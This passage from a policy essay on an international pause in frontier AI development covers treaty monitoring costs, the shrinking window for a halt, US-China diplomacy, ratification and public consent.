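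Deterring a government is also a low standard. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring sufficient for deterrence would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. A government that would tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance of successful cheating would need a detection rate of 0.19 a month. At Gan's prices, that would cost 5.2, more than three times the value Gan puts on cooperation. People who fear extinction would want the higher standard, though they would also value cooperation more than Gan does.

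The more useful result is which changes make the agreement last longer:

- **Cheaper monitoring:** halving the cost moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 31.8. Doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.
- **Faster responses:** if restarting takes one month, the date falls to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9.
- **Shared safety research:** if the treaty makes the follower do as much safety research as the leader, a pause becomes safer and worth more to both, and the date moves to month 25.5.
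- **Slower growth in computing power:** if it doubled every three months instead of six, the date would fall to month 10.9. If it stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop shrinking.

Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the MIRI draft's measures, so a treaty of that kind could directly delay the last workable date for a halt. Plan A needs something similar because its pause would last 60 months. When Gan modelled slower AI progress and a 72-month pause, the last workable date was still only month 19.1.

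Rivals have less time when they are more equally matched. If a follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so no agreement could begin at the baseline cost. This gives the United States a reason to negotiate while it is ahead, but gives China a reason to wait.

### The shrinking option to stop

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argues that governments that don't want a halt today should still protect their ability to impose one later. He describes 15 ways they could lose that ability. He classes four as reversible, such as a refusal to accept inspectors, and six as difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody tracks. He considers the other five almost impossible to undo, such as a better algorithm becoming widely known or a dangerous model being released.

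Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, even if it had not been released, inspectors would have to monitor the use of models as well as their training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because a developer makes many copies during training and cannot prove that it has destroyed them all.

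Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build another model that causes a catastrophe. By that definition, part of the window for a halt may already have closed if METR is right that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return until after passing it.

That reasoning could justify almost any precaution against almost any technology, so the burden each measure imposes matters. His less burdensome proposals include a register of chips, devices that report a chip's location, and research into monitoring. These would also help a government that wanted only to enforce export controls or license training. His suggestion that governments restrict small buyers' purchases of AI chips is more burdensome, because universities and start-ups would have to rent computing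 power from the large cloud companies, some of which compete with them.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have begun to talk about AI risks but are far from agreeing to a halt. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned another exchange by November. The British prime minister has called for a global pact, while Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

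A channel for incidents does not limit training, but it could be a first step towards a treaty that does. Barnett recommends that the two powers start by telling each other where their main data centres are and what their models can do. The MIRI draft also comes with a gradual route that begins with transparency and adds limits as trust and political support grow. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, but both governments already believed that the weapons could destroy them. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was as worried about superintelligence in mid-2025.

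### Where the public enters

In the United States, voters would have their clearest say through the Senate, which must approve a treaty by two-thirds of the members present. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. Prison sentences for forbidden research would also need an ordinary law, so the House would vote too. A president could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but the next president could cancel it just as easily. Even a ratified treaty is not secure, since Trump took the United States out of a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 without a Senate vote.

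Voters may not hold a government to its promise either. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. They also note that a government's intentions can change with its leaders. A halt meant to last for decades would have to continue through many elections.

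China's legislature would ratify a treaty too, but Chinese voters do not choose its members in competitive elections, so the treaty would lack their consent, like everything else their government signs. A halt would still protect them from the risk, and a government needs less public agreement to refuse a danger than to impose one. Smaller countries are in a more troubling position. Under the MIRI draft, a country that refused to join would lose access to advanced AI chips and might face sanctions, under rules that two governments had largely written.

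Inspections would also be hard for the public to follow. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Inspectors would see military sites and trade secrets, so most of their findings would stay confidential. If a government announced that it had caught its rival cheating, citizens would have to take its word for it. In 2003 the American and British governments justified invading Iraq with intelligence about its weapons that turned out to be wrong. A committee of legislators with security clearance could read the full reports, and the inspectors could publish their conclusions without the evidence.

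Under the MIRI draft, member governments decide when to lift the halt, led by the executive council. Scher and colleagues present their plan as a way to carry out the Statement on Superintelligence, but their suggested conditions for ending the halt don't include the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement requires. Negotiators could add a condition of this kind by requiring each member's legislature to vote before the council lifts the halt, perhaps after a citizens' assembly has studied the evidence. Such a vote would reveal little about public support in countries without free elections.

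That vote should not be required when one side catches the other cheating. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting makes the agreement's last workable date eight months earlier, so a long debate in Congress would make cheating more tempting. Legislators could decide in advance what evidence would justify a restart, how far it could go, and when the government must return for their approval.
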